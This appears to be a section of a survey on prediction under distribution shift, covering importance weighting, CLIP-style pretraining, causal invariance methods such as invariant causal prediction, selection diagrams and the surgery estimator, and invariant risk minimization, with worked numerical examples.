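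Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, including most distributionally robust methods. In linear regression with more parameters than training cases, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights. Only one such combination fits all the training outcomes exactly, so every weighting that reaches zero training loss ends at the same model. They proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. Adding a small penalty on large parameters doesn't change these results unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

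Byrd and Lipton varied the weights by class, as is done to correct label shift. The linear argument holds for any positive weights on individual cases, so it also covers weights based on inputs. Weighting may therefore accomplish nothing, but that doesn't make the unweighted model good. Zhai and colleagues start from the observation that ERM does badly under distribution shift and consider their own result sobering.

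Several replies to Byrd and Lipton limit the finding. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the exponential tail of the loss rather than the size of the network. They used a loss that falls like 1/z when the margin z is large. With this loss, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, however large the margin becomes, because w/z = 1/(z/w). In experiments with neural networks, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percent in test accuracy. But the best weights were no longer the density ratios. In their theoretical example, if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

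Stopping training early also preserves the effect of weights. Byrd and Lipton found that a version of BERT, which developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, needed more than 100 before extreme weights stopped affecting its predictions. Many networks used in practice therefore stop training while weights still matter. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart after 40 steps but needed 183 for the two rare ones. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their mathematical model, weights change the order in which the network learns but not its final solution.

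In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) replicated both results but found that the L2 penalty helped only when the training classes were balanced. An analyst who relies on the penalty has no principled way to choose its strength, because the right weights now depend on an unrelated setting. Discarding cases from the common class did change the final predictions, so it may be an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful.

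### Pretraining on broad data

Theory guarantees little about inputs unlike any in the source data. The practical answer is to add data until few such inputs remain. Pretraining does this by fitting a model to a large, general dataset before it is used for a particular task.

The best-known early evidence comes from image classification. ImageNet contains 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Other researchers later built test sets that show the same kinds of object under different conditions. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and against random backgrounds. Most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and years of work on special training methods had hardly reduced this drop.

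*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify ImageNet photographs without being trained on ImageNet, by comparing each photograph with the names of the classes. Its accuracy was only 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Across a range of such tests, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted data by up to 75 percent.

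Better models usually do better on both the original test and the shifted one, so simply comparing accuracies can mislead. Researchers therefore fit a curve that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on ImageNet. A new model's effective robustness is the amount by which its accuracy on the shifted test exceeds this prediction. For example, if standard models that score 75 percent on ImageNet average 63 percent on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75 percent on ImageNet and 69 percent on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

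CLIP differed from earlier models in its data, its use of language and its loss function, and any of these might have made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated these possible causes. They recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the images and captions with CLIP's method and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The captions did not improve effective robustness. The caption-trained model reached 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7 percent on the sketches.

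In the opposite experiment, Fang and colleagues kept a broad collection of 15 million web images and removed the language model. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then assigned class labels by searching the captions for class names. This simpler procedure achieved accuracy similar to CLIP's. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, so dataset size alone does not explain the robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the diversity of its training images. Language helps indirectly, because captions allow researchers to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

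*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later found the same division. Models pretrained on any of six broad collections were robust, but models pretrained on the captioned ImageNet photographs were not. Fine-tuning a robust model on ImageNet made it less robust, though still more robust than standard models. Specializing a broadly trained model can therefore remove some of the robustness it gained from broad training.

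### Familiar images or better features

A broad dataset might help only because it contains images like those in the test set. Web images include sketches, so sketches are not a new environment for a model trained on thousands of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near duplicates of 3.1 percent of the test sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 percent in ImageNet. CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the sketches that had no similar counterpart in its training data and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate.

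Sketches without a counterpart may also be harder for other reasons, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed close matches from LAION and retrained CLIP. They removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than that test image's closest match in ImageNet, so that the remaining training data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. CLIP's accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall, so close matches do not explain most of its advantage.

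The experiment removed individual images that were too similar to a test image, so sketches of other subjects could stay in the training data. CLIP may have learned from them how sketches relate to objects. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that CLIP would have coped with sketches if it had never seen any. Breadth also isn't valuable in itself. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only the 100 million images most similar to six standard tests, a model trained on them matched the performance of one trained on the full collection.

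Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found a similar effect of pretraining in datasets that researchers use to compare ERM with methods designed for new environments. They took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, trained it further on several environments, and tested it on another that they had left out of training. In one version they retrained the whole network, and in the other they retrained only its last layer, which left the pretrained features unchanged.

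| Environment left out | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (PACS dataset) | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Sketches (PACS dataset) | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Average of four styles (OfficeHome dataset) | 67.9% | 65.5% |

The additional training on other environments didn't improve accuracy on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, but raised it by 31 points on sketches, which don't. Yu and colleagues regard the photograph result as a leak of test information that makes comparisons between methods unfair. A developer who only wants accurate predictions benefits from the same leak, because pretraining has already exposed the model to data like that in the new environment.

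The benefit also depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's gains were mostly on natural shifts, such as the new photographs in ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

CLIP is several generations old, and current models train on far more varied data. If a developer has not published a model's training set, outsiders cannot repeat on it the experiments done on CLIP's data, so a high score does not show how well the model performs on data unlike its training data.

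### Selection on unrecorded variables

The theory in favour of one flexible model assumes that P(Y|X) is the same in the training data and in use. Selection on unrecorded variables breaks this assumption, so a flexible model accurately learns a relation that does not hold in use. In the loan example, where the officers read references that the database lacks, the model learns a default rate of 17.5 percent instead of 25 percent. Increasing the sample from 600 to 600,000 loans from the same process reduces the standard error from about 1.6 percentage points to 0.05, but the estimate is still centred on 17.5 percent.

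Adding data from more lenders does not necessarily help. Suppose a second bank serves the same kind of applicants but approves 60 percent of them at random, so that 25 percent of its borrowers default. A model trained on an equal number of loans from each bank, with no record of which bank made each loan, learns a default rate of 21 percent. This is closer to the true rate only because the second bank selected at random. If its officers had read the references too, the pooled rate would be 17.5 percent again. A model that is also told which bank made each loan learns both rates, but the repayment records can't be used to determine which rate holds for applicants in general.

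Pooling data can even add a misleading clue, as it did for Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. That network still did better in Indiana than networks trained on data from a single hospital system.

Recording more variables can solve a problem that remains no matter how many cases are added. For the bank, recording the references is enough, as long as the officers use no other unrecorded information.

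## The case for predicting from causes

Advocates of causal prediction predict an outcome from its causes and leave out its effects, even if including the effects would raise accuracy on held-out data. They expect the relation between causes and outcome to hold under changes that break other relations in the data.

### Independent mechanisms

This expectation rests on an assumption about how the world generates data. Each variable in a causal graph has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its parents. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

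P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

According to the principle of independent mechanisms, which Schölkopf (2019) sets out in *Causality for Machine Learning*, changing one of these factors does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables can still be strongly related. The idea goes back at least to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in the 1940s that a change to one structural equation leaves the others intact.

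Schölkopf's example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, so the joint distributions differ. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so P(temperature | altitude) should be similar. P(altitude | temperature) can differ because it also depends on how many stations each country has built on mountains.

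Any difference between two environments must come from a change in at least one mechanism. Schölkopf hypothesizes that small changes usually affect only a few mechanisms. If so, only a few parts of a model built from mechanisms need updating when the model is used in a new environment.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

This principle is why Schölkopf and colleagues expect covariate shift when the inputs cause the outcome, since P(X) and P(Y|X) are then separate mechanisms. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut pieces out of a copied gene and join the rest. Genomes differ between species, but the splicing machinery has probably changed little during evolution. A model that predicts splicing from the genetic sequence of one species might therefore work for another.

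If the inputs are effects of the outcome, the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y). The quantities that matter for prediction mix the two:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y) P(x|y)
P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y) / P(x)

A change in either mechanism generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). Covariate shift would require the two mechanisms to change together in a way that happens to leave P(Y|X) unchanged. In the spam example, the share of spam rose from 30 to 70 percent, and a certain word was eight times as common in spam as in legitimate email. For the word to imply the same probability of spam as before, that ratio would have to fall to about 1.5, and the ratio for every other word would have to change to match too.

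The argument can be tested with unlabelled data, which provide more information about P(X). If the inputs are causes, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so unlabelled data should not help a learner estimate P(Y|X). If the inputs are effects, unlabelled data may help. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with results from three earlier studies of learning with unlabelled data and found that the results supported it. This evidence for the principle is indirect because those studies didn't change the environment.

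Many tasks involve predicting from both causes and effects. A doctor diagnosing a disease may know that a patient smokes and has a cough, and has to decide how much to rely on each.

### An example with three variables

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a simple model of this situation. With the variances fixed at convenient values, it is

X₁ := noise with variance 10
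Y := X₁ + noise with variance 10
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are normal and independent and average zero. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect.

X₁ predicts Y with error variance 10, and X₂ is a further measurement of Y with error variance 1. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its error variance:

(X₁/10 + X₂/1) / (1/10 + 1) = (X₁ + 10·X₂) / 11

Substituting the equation for X₂ gives this prediction an error of (noise in Y − 10 · noise in X₂)/11, so its expected squared error is (10 + 100)/121 ≈ 0.91. Predicting Y from X₁ alone has an expected squared error of 10. Empirical risk minimization would therefore use both inputs, and doing so would also give the lower error on held-out data from the same source.

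Now keep both prediction rules fixed and change the environment.

| Change | Error with both inputs | Error with X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 10 |
| Variance of X₁ rises to 1,000 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Noise variance of X₂ rises to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Noise variance of X₂ rises to 100 | 82.7 | 10 |
| X₂ becomes −Y + noise | 70.3 | 10 |
| X₂ is stuck at 100 | 8,283 | 10 |

The change in the variance of X₁ is a pure covariate shift. It doesn't increase either rule's error, because those errors come only from the noise in Y and X₂. The other changes alter the mechanism of X₂, and therefore P(Y|X₁, X₂). If only the noise in X₂ grows, using both inputs remains better until the noise variance, originally 1, passes 12. If the sign flips, the rule that uses both inputs sharply raises its prediction when X₂ is strong evidence for a low Y, and its error is much larger than the 20 that results from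 always guessing zero.

### Why predicting from causes is the safest choice

In the table, the predictor that uses X₁ alone has an error of 10 whatever happens to X₂. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that no predictor f(X₁, X₂) has a smaller worst-case error across all target distributions in which P(Y|X₁) is the same as in the source.

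1. One of the allowed targets has X₂ independent of both X₁ and Y. For instance, the instrument that measures X₂ may have broken and started to produce random numbers.
2. In that target, fix X₂ at some value x₂. Then f(X₁, x₂) is a function of X₁ alone. No function of X₁ has a smaller expected squared error than the conditional mean E[Y|X₁] = X₁, whose error is 10. Since X₂ carries no information about X₁ or Y, this holds at every x₂, and so also on average. The error of f in this target is at least 10.
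3. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least 10. Predicting Y by X₁ has an error of exactly 10 in every allowed target, so it is minimax optimal.

The proof works for any number of inputs and for nonlinear relations. It requires only a set of inputs whose relation to Y is the same in the source and in every allowed target. The parents of Y are such a set if nothing intervenes on Y itself. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) starts from a worst-case prediction problem and describes the causal parameters of a linear model as its solution. In the example, if X₂ can get stuck at any value, a linear rule that gives it any weight has an infinite worst-case error, so the advantage of predicting from causes is unlimited.

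A developer may care more about average performance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider effects of the form X₂ = γY + noise, where the multiplier γ varies at random between environments. They prove that if γ averages zero, predicting from causes is at least as good on average as fitting all the inputs to the pooled data. If its average is not zero, this holds only when γ varies enough. In the three-variable example, if γ averages 1, its value in training, X₁ alone has a lower average error than the rule with both inputs only when the standard deviation of γ exceeds about 0.74. With that much variation, a normally distributed γ would be negative in about one environment in eleven, so the effect must be quite unreliable before predicting from causes does better on average.

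### The assumptions

The case for predicting Y from its causes depends on three assumptions: the data include all the parents of Y, the mechanism that generates Y stays the same, and the other mechanisms may change without limit.

If a parent of Y is not recorded, P(Y | recorded parents) can change between environments because the missing parent's distribution changes. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes the graphs in which this conditional distribution still stays the same. Anchor regression allows for hidden common causes by protecting only against shifts of limited size.

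The mechanism of Y may also change. If Y becomes 2X₁ + noise, the error from predicting with X₁ alone doubles from 10 to 20, but the error with both inputs rises only from 0.91 to 0.99, because X₂ still measures Y well however Y was produced. Predicting from causes therefore protects against changes in the effects but leaves the predictor exposed to changes in the outcome's own mechanism. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot test whether P(Y|X₁) will be the same in the target. They believe that no interesting claim about an unseen environment is possible without some such assumption.

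Selection can break the assumption even when the mechanism is stable in the population. In the earlier example of smoking, disease and cough, 20 percent of smokers have the disease, but 50 percent of smokers who cough have it. If a clinic's records include only people who cough, a model that predicts disease from smoking alone learns a risk of 50 percent for smokers, which is too high for smokers in general. Using only causes of the disease as inputs, such as smoking, doesn't correct for selection on one of its effects, such as cough.

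Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a method for predicting an outcome whose mechanism has changed, provided that the mechanism of some effect of the outcome is stable. Suppose that among patients with certain risk factors, a blood marker averages 8 in those with the disease and 3 in those without it, at every hospital. If it averages 5 among such patients at a new hospital, the share p who have the disease satisfies 8p + 3(1 − p) = 5, so p is 40 percent. Black-box shift estimation uses the same calculation for label shift, but here it is repeated at each value of the causes. The method needs inputs from the new hospital but no diagnoses. It beat the alternatives they tried, both on simulated data and on measurements from a laboratory light tunnel in which experimenters control each change.

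The assumption of unlimited change does the most harm if it is false. The minimax proof allows for the possibility that X₂ becomes useless. If X₂'s mechanism is stable, a developer who leaves X₂ out gets an error of 10 instead of 0.91, for no benefit. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of cow and camel pictures. Suppose 95 percent of the cows stand on grass and 95 percent of the camels on sand in one environment, and 70 percent of each do so in another. An invariant model ignores the background because its relation to the animal varies. That is wise if a new environment might put every cow on sand, but it discards useful information wherever the usual pattern holds more than half the time.

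*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs a more extreme case. Ten causes determine a yes-or-no outcome Y, except that an unrecorded factor flips it 20 percent of the time. A variable W indicates almost perfectly whether Y was flipped in the two source environments, but not in the target. Another variable, Z, copies Y 90 percent of the time and W the other 10 percent.

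| Inputs | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Although the causal predictor is perfectly stable, it does four to seven times worse than a predictor that uses Z, an effect whose mechanism doesn't change here. The minimax theorem still holds, but it covers targets in which Z's mechanism could change, and this example excludes those. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that even using all the inputs known to be stable does not always give the smallest worst-case error.

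A few labelled cases from the target can show whether an effect is still a reliable predictor. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies linear regression with a list of candidate input sets, such as the causes of skin cancer with or without a certain symptom. Each candidate has a model trained on plentiful source data, so the target labels are needed only to choose between them. The choice succeeds if the candidates' target errors differ by more than about log(number of candidates)/n, where n is the number of labelled target cases. The paper proves that no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate when the differences are smaller. In the three-variable example, the difference is 9 if X₂ still works and 60 if its sign has flipped, so a small sample would be enough. Large shifts make causal knowledge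 more useful because they make the wrong candidates easier to recognize.

### Finding the causes

All of this presupposes that someone knows which inputs are causes. Economists had long known that causal relations are invariant. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed the implication and used invariance to find the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from at least two environments and works as follows:

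1. Take every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, fit a model of Y and test whether the relation is the same in all environments, for example by comparing the means and variances of the prediction errors.
3. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5 percent.
4. Report the inputs that appear in every subset kept.

With probability at least 1 − α, every reported input is a parent of Y. The true set of parents is one of the subsets tested, and since it is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test accepts it, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only parents. This guarantee needs no correction for the number of subsets. It also holds if the analyst doesn't know what differs between the environments, as long as all the parents are recorded and nothing has acted directly on Y.

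The guarantee covers false discoveries but not missed ones. The next table shows the outcome for the three-variable example, with unlimited data from the original environment and a second environment that differs as described.

| Subset | X₁'s variance is 20 | X₂'s noise variance is 5 | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | Rejected | Kept | Rejected |
| X₁ | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| X₂ | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
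| X₁ and X₂ | Kept | Rejected | Rejected |
| Reported causes | X₁ | None | X₁ |

If only X₂ changes, Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset passes and the method returns nothing. Gu and colleagues note that this easily happens when the environments differ too little.

Invariance is also hard to test with finite data. When X₁'s variance doubles, the best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone changes only from 0.952 to 0.968. Comparing error variances would take about 70,000 cases per environment for the difference to reach two standard errors. With fewer cases, the test will often keep both X₁ alone and X₂ alone, and the intersection will be empty. Comparing the coefficients directly takes only about 1,300 cases. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, therefore require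 both the coefficients and the errors to be equal across environments. In their experiments, this method found more causes than invariant causal prediction did.

The tests can also reject subsets that are truly invariant. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) found that two natural designs for an invariance test did this far too often, and the best alternative still did it more often than it should. The guarantee fails if the test rejects the true parents too often. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a change in the variance of the noise in Y also causes problems. If that variance rises from 10 to 20, the coefficient of X₁ stays at 1, but the errors no longer have the same distribution, so the test rejects the correct subset.

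The intersection is unsuitable for an analyst who wants predictions rather than a list of causes. If all the environments are identical, every subset passes in the ideal case, so the intersection is empty. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues choose the passing subset that predicts best on held-out data. In the table's middle case, this method selects X₁, while the intersection is empty. When only X₁'s variance has changed, it selects both inputs and has an error of 0.91. This choice gives no protection if X₂ changes later, because nothing in the training environments indicates that it might. Patel shows that if the environments vary enough, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants. The smallest of these is the set of parents.

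Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested their method on gene activity data, using 160 ordinary samples and roughly 1,500 in which experimenters had deleted one gene. They predicted one gene's activity from that of ten others and tested each prediction on a sample in which one of those ten had been deleted. In 39 cases the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene, and a model trained on the pooled data with all ten inputs did well. In the other 269 it was not a cause, and the pooled model made more severe errors than their method. Their method gave reasonable predictions in both groups without information about which genes were causes. On school data, where the environments probably differed less, it did no better than pooling.

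### The cost of searching

With p inputs there are 2^p subsets, which is 1,024 for ten inputs, about a million for twenty and about 10^15 for fifty. Peters and colleagues have an algorithm that can often stop early, but in the worst case it must test every subset. Analysts therefore usually reduce the number of inputs first, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues did for the genes. This works if the screening keeps all the causes.

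Gu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists, even with linear relations, two environments and exact knowledge of both distributions. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a fast general algorithm for any of them, and none exists unless P = NP. Ordinary linear regression with the same data takes a simple calculation.

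A method can still be fast on many practical problems. For each input, Zhang and colleagues search for the subset of the other inputs that is closest to invariant. If even that subset is clearly not invariant, the input must be a cause. An optimization algorithm rules out large groups of subsets at once instead of testing each one, and it bounds how far its answer could be from the best.

Gu and colleagues instead relax the goal. They fit a model with all the inputs to the pooled data, but penalize each input more heavily the more the predictions that use it vary between environments. No penalty gives ordinary least squares, a large penalty gives the causal predictor under extra conditions on the data, and intermediate penalties give a compromise. A developer can therefore keep some of the accuracy from a moderately reliable effect rather than accept it fully or discard it.

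### Selection diagrams

Even without data from several environments, people who know a field often know what is likely to differ between them. Selection diagrams, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011, record this knowledge. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes, usually drawn as squares. An arrow from a square to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between environments. If a variable has no such arrow, its mechanism is assumed to be the same everywhere. The squares are also called selection variables, but they don't indicate which cases enter a dataset.

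A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the source data together determine its value in the target. In the simplest case, the prediction P(Y|Z) is the same in every environment, which holds if the graph implies that Y is independent of the squares given the inputs Z. Suppose that squares point to X₁ and X₂ in the three-variable example. X₂ is then a collider, a common effect of Y and a square, so using it as an input makes the two dependent. The prediction is therefore stable only when X₁ is the sole input. If the square at X₂ is removed, the prediction from both inputs is also stable.

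Sometimes no useful set of inputs is stable. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not in the data, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because of the risk of heart disease. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the diagram has a square pointing to aspirin. Aspirin is a common effect of smoking and prescribing habits, and pain is an effect of aspirin. Using either as an input therefore relates prescribing habits to smoking, and through smoking to cancer. The only stable prediction of this kind ignores both inputs and gives every patient the average risk.

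### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues' solution, the surgery estimator, predicts as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside. In the graph, this intervention removes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the square. Nothing then connects the square to the prediction, which proves that the prediction is stable. For a patient with pain C and aspirin use A, the probability of cancer T becomes

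P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

where do(A) denotes the intervention. Both factors on the right can be estimated from source data without any record of smoking, and neither depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin.

In an invented example, half the patients smoke, and 20 percent of smokers and 4 percent of non-smokers have cancer, so the average risk is 12 percent. Among patients with cancer, 80 percent have chest pain without aspirin and 40 percent have it with aspirin. Among patients without cancer, 20 percent have chest pain without aspirin and 5 percent have it with aspirin. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers, while a new hospital gives it to 20 percent of smokers and 80 percent of non-smokers.

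| Patient with chest pain | Cancer risk at training hospital | Cancer risk at new hospital | Surgery estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes aspirin | 62% | 38% | 52% |
| Takes no aspirin | 24% | 45% | 35% |

An ordinary model learns the risks at the training hospital, partly by treating aspirin as a sign of smoking. That is wrong at the new hospital, where the model ranks the two kinds of patient in the wrong order. The surgery estimate uses aspirin only to interpret the pain, since pain despite aspirin is more alarming. This estimate is the same at both hospitals and not exactly right at either. At the new hospital it is off by 10 to 14 percentage points, compared with 21 to 24 for the ordinary model.

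In general, the algorithm lists the variables with an arrow from a square and considers every interventional distribution that sets at least those variables. An existing procedure determines which of these distributions can be computed from the source data, and the surgery estimator is the computable one that predicts best on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this finds stable predictions in strictly more situations than choosing a subset of inputs, including some in which the mechanism of the outcome varies. But the method requires the causal graph, and a missing arrow from a square can make the prediction unstable in a way that source data cannot reveal. When they tested the estimator on real data with an uncertain graph, it was competitive with methods that learn only from data.

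### Bounding the risk

A stable prediction doesn't imply a stable error rate. Suppose a hospital diagnoses cancer in patients who have chest pain despite taking aspirin, and in nobody else. Let a be the share of cancer patients who take aspirin and b the share of other patients who do. The rule misses the cancer patients who do not meet its condition and wrongly flags the other patients who do, so its error rate is

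0.12 − 0.12 · 0.40 · a + 0.88 · 0.05 · b = 0.12 − 0.048a + 0.044b

At the training hospital, a is 0.70 and b is 0.47, which gives an error rate of 10.7 percent. At a new hospital, a and b depend on local habits, so the source data and the diagram only bound the error rate. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, it lies between 7.2 and 16.4 percent under any prescription policy. Diagnosing nobody gives an error rate of 12 percent everywhere, so a hospital concerned only with the worst case would prefer that.

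Jalaldoust and colleagues call this kind of reasoning partial transportability and give a general method for it. They define the worst-case target risk as the largest risk in any causal model that fits the source data and the selection diagram. Unobserved variables in these models could take any form, but if the recorded variables have finitely many values, a finite description of each model is enough. With one yes-or-no input X and a yes-or-no outcome Y, each person has a value of X and one of four response types: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. The probabilities of these eight combinations describe every possible model, including those with hidden common causes.

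The computer searches for the probabilities that maximize the target risk. The model for each source must reproduce that source's data, and any mechanism without a square must be the same in the source and the target. The number of response types grows very quickly with the number of variables, so for larger problems Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search by gradient descent. This search may stop short of the true maximum and understate the risk. They also give a procedure, causal robust optimization, to search for the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk. Such a predictor may use an effect like Z in their example, because its mechanism is stable according to the diagram.

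The bound depends on the accuracy of the diagram, and it can be too wide to be useful if many mechanisms may change. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) extends the approach to the features of pretrained networks, where nobody can draw a graph of individual pixels. It assumes that the input and the outcome share a single unobserved cause, and that only the distribution of that cause varies between environments. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies a case where the target shares the function that generates Y with a source, but P(Y|X) is still not transportable. In that case, causal robust optimization achieved a useful error rate without any target data. It beat a model trained only on labelled target cases when there were few of them, but the advantage disappeared as their number grew.

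## The case for learning invariant representations from several environments

Invariant causal prediction and selection diagrams work with inputs that could be causes, such as smoking or altitude. A photograph consists of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and the same pixel may show a cow's ear in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the animal. Words pose a similar problem because their meaning depends on context. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that causation runs between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels. A learner must therefore compute useful variables from the pixels before it can check whether their relation to the outcome is stable. The function Φ that computes these variables is called a representation.

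The check requires separate data from several environments. Suppose 80 percent of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90 percent in pictures from another. If an analyst pools equal numbers of pictures from each, 85 percent of the cows stand on grass, and the analyst can no longer see that this share varies between countries while the shape of a cow does not. Researchers often discard such evidence as standard practice. The makers of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike, but it hides which features of a digit change from writer to writer.

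### Matching feature distributions

One approach looks for a representation that has the same distribution in every environment. Its usual justification is a bound by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier w applied to the representation Φ,

target error ≤ source error + distance between P_S(Φ(X)) and P_T(Φ(X)) + λ*

where λ* is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier can achieve using Φ. Adversarial training tries to reduce the first two terms together. One network computes Φ(x), a second predicts the outcome from it, and a third guesses which environment x came from. Training improves the third network's guesses while changing Φ to make them fail. If the third network can do no better than chance, the distributions are about the same. The method needs inputs from the target but no outcomes.

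Matching the distribution of Φ(X) across environments fails if the outcome is more common in one environment than in the other. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, half the source cases and 90 percent of the target cases are positive. If Φ(X) has the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses it labels the same share of cases positive in each. A classifier that is perfect in the source therefore labels only half the target cases positive, and its accuracy there is at most 60 percent. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20 percent, apparently by mistake.) Reducing the distance between the feature distributions to zero has raised λ* to at least 0.4. λ* depends on Φ, although users of the bound often treat it as a constant. Similarly, the two hospital systems studied by Zech and colleagues had pneumonia rates of 34.2 and 1.2 percent, so with matched features the error rates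 at the two would add up to at least 33 percent.

Matching also fails if the causes shift. In the three-variable example, X₁ causes Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. If X₁ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, a representation that preserves X₁ cannot have the same distribution in both. Matching therefore excludes X₁, the only input whose relation to Y is stable.

A refinement matches the distribution of Φ(X) separately within each outcome class, which removes the problem with class proportions but still fails under covariate shift. In the example of smoking and disease, region B has more smokers than region A, but the risk for each smoker is the same. Smokers make up 50 percent of the people with the disease in A and 94 percent in B, so this method would discard smoking as a predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues show that when only the distribution of a discrete input changes,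 matching within classes rules out all useful representations for almost every such change, even though the raw input already has a stable relation to the outcome.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), compares the relation between Φ(X) and Y across environments, and lets the distribution of Φ(X) vary. A representation is invariant if a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that the average of Y at each value of Φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value occurs. A representation that is always zero can pass this test too, so IRM looks for the most accurate one that passes:

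minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w
subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

R_e is the risk in environment e. The problem has two levels because checking each candidate Φ requires a separate minimization in every environment.

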